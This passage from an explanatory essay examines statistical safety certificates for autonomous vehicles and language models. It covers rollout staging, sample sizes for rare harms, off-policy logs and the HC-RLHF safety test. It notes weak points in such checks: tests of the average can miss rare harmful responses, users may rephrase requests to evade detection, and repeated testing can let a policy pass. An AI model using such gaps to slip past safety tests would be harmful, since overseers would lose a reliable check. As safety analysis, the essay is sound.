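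In a staged rollout, each stage provides evidence for the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a version called confidence bootstrapping, which ties the size of each stage to a cautious prediction from the failure-free operation so far. A formula from Littlewood and Strigini shows how slowly this might go. For an observer who starts with no prior belief, the probability of surviving a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is

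t₀ / (t₀ + t).

To keep the chance of a failure in the next stage at 5%, that stage can add only about a nineteenth of the operating time so far. After 1,000 hours without a failure, that is about 53 hours. The first stage has no earlier operating time to draw on, so a certificate from logged data is most useful there.

Monitoring can catch changes that happen after the log ends. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, monitors continuously after release to find new hazards and refine the system, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025). But by the time monitoring finds a hazard, passengers and other road users have already been exposed to the policy.

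### How many episodes a rare harm takes

Suppose the limit is one harmful episode in 10,000. If a policy's true rate is p, the probability of no harm in n independent test runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a harmless test to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, this probability must be at most 0.05 when p = 0.0001:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000.

If one harmful episode occurs, the number of episodes needed rises to about 47,000. Acceptable policies can easily fail this test. To have a 90% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without harm, a policy must cause harm in no more than about one in 284,000 episodes, a rate 28 times lower than the limit.

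A log usually has to be larger than a direct test of the new policy. If no weight exceeds W, the new policy's rate of harm is at most W times the old policy's. If a log of n episodes contains no harm, then with 95% confidence the old policy's rate is at most about 3/n, so the new policy's rate is at most about 3W/n. To certify a rate of at most one in 10,000, the analyst needs about 30,000 × W episodes without harm. This bound is exact if the old policy could take every action the new one might take and the logged probabilities are correct. It is also simpler and tighter here than the empirical Bernstein bound, which required 172,000 decisions for the fast/slow weights.

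The largest weight may be much larger than the typical one, so the table also gives a more optimistic figure, 30,000 times the mean squared weight. The mean squared weight is the factor by which the variance grows when a rare harm is equally likely in every kind of episode. The figure is useful for planning but is not a bound.

| Decisions per episode | Episodes run under the new policy | Logged episodes, optimistic figure | Logged episodes, exact bound |
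|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 37,000 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 280,000 | 31 million |
| 20 | 30,000 | 2.6 million | 31 billion |
| 50 | 30,000 | 2.1 billion | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ |

For single decisions, the log compares well, especially since it may already exist. If the new policy is more cautious than the old one, going fast with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, the largest weight is 1.125 and about 34,000 logged decisions are enough. But these figures hold only if the log contains no harm. An old policy that caused harm once in 10,000 decisions would have a 0.25% chance of producing 60,000 harmless ones.

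### Ultra-high reliability

Some systems have to be far safer than this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Extrapolating from the rate at which engineers find and fix bugs doesn't help much. For six programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. They allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing might be enough.

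Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe. By the formula above, an observer with no prior belief who has seen t₀ hours without failure should give even odds of another t₀ failure-free hours. An observer who has seen only 1,000 hours of testing would essentially have to believe from the start that the system will survive a million hours to give even odds that it will. A good record by the developers adds little. If their method has succeeded ten times out of ten, similar reasoning gives it an 11/12 probability of succeeding next time.

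*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) observes that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test set-up, and about the program that decides whether each output is correct, now matter more. Littlewood and Strigini deny having proposed any fixed numerical ceiling on what engineers can show, because that depends on the system and the evidence available. Similarly, a very large log may make sampling error negligible, but it does not remove any errors in the recorded probabilities.

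According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognizes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### The same test for language models

HC-RLHF, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, applies a Seldonian safety test to language models. It works as follows:

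1. Train the cost model described earlier, and a separate reward model on people's judgments of which of two responses is more helpful.
2. Split the prompts into one set for training the language model and another for the safety test.
3. Train the language model to maximize reward under a deliberately strict version of the cost limit. The strict version adds to the average cost twice the margin that the final test will need and four times the margin for the current batch.
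4. Generate new responses to the held-out prompts, score them with the cost model, and compare an upper bound on the average score, from Student's t, with the limit.

In step 4, the responses come from the new model, so the analyst needs no importance weights. HC-RLHF takes the split and the test from the Seldonian approach but has no off-policy step. It can omit that step because generating a response in a laboratory is easy and normally harms nobody. Weighting old responses would be much harder. If each word fragment is a decision with a mean squared ratio of 1.05, a response of 500 fragments has a mean squared weight of about 4 × 10¹⁰. Fresh responses cannot replace a log, though, when the harm depends on how real users or systems react.

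The experiments used three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the method never returned a model over the limit. An algorithm that failed 10% of the time would do this well in about 4% of such experiments, so the result is reasonably good evidence for the guarantee. However, the trials drew their data by resampling, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate passed, so the trials never showed the test rejecting a bad one.

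A second experiment tried five limits, with 4,000 prompts for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, met only the three loosest. Each limit had only one trial. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with the rest tied. This difference is borderline statistically significant.

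The proof assumes that the cost scores are normally distributed. With thousands of prompts, the average will usually be close enough to normal, and Hoeffding's inequality is an alternative if the scores have known bounds. A bigger problem is that the test checks only the average, so it can miss rare responses with high cost scores. A model that scores −5 on 99% of prompts and +20 on the remaining 1% averages −4.75, well below a limit of zero. The guarantee also depends on the mix of prompts staying the same, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

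### Should a certificate be grounds for approval?

The main arguments for including a certificate in a safety case are its explicit error rate and the test's ability to return No Solution Found. The organization has to state a limit and an error rate before the test, and critics can check the calculation and challenge each premise separately. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders do this, and say they know of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI. Because the test can return No Solution Found, it is also harder to turn the certificate into a formality, which safety engineers call "paper safety". This advantage disappears if the organization keeps testing until something passes, or releases the policy despite the result.

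Feakins and colleagues object to basing approval mainly on tests of a finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step in the safety argument. They criticize safety cases for frontier AI that depend on the developer finding no problems at deployment. A certificate is also evidence about a finished system. It can show that a policy's average cost is low without showing why, which makes it harder to judge whether the cost will stay low in new conditions.

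A certificate is also no help if it covers the wrong cost, which can happen when the records are flawed. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned action. A log may record that the monitor was wrong without recording whether it gave a false alarm or missed a hazard. They found that attempts to use such data conservatively can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even with a detailed log, the correct label can be uncertain, because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether there would have been an accident without the braking.

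The analyst cannot test some of the premises from the log, including the absence of hidden factors when nobody recorded the action probabilities. The analyst can check how well the log represents the new policy's behavior, and Steier recommends doing this first and not deploying the policy if the match is poor. A certificate seems a much better reason to begin a small, closely monitored trial than to approve a full release, because a trial can expose a false premise while few people are at risk.

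The risk of a wrong approval also grows with the number of releases. If an organization tests 50 successive versions at δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows an average of up to 2.5 wrong approvals. To keep the chance of any wrong approval at or below 5%, it would have to test each version at δ = 0.001. For a harm with a limit of one in 10,000, this raises the required number of harmless test runs from 30,000 to 69,000 per version.

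An organization that doesn't know how many versions there will be can give the k-th one an error rate of 0.05 / (k(k + 1)), because these rates add up to at most 0.05 for any number of versions. The fiftieth version would then need about 108,000 harmless runs.
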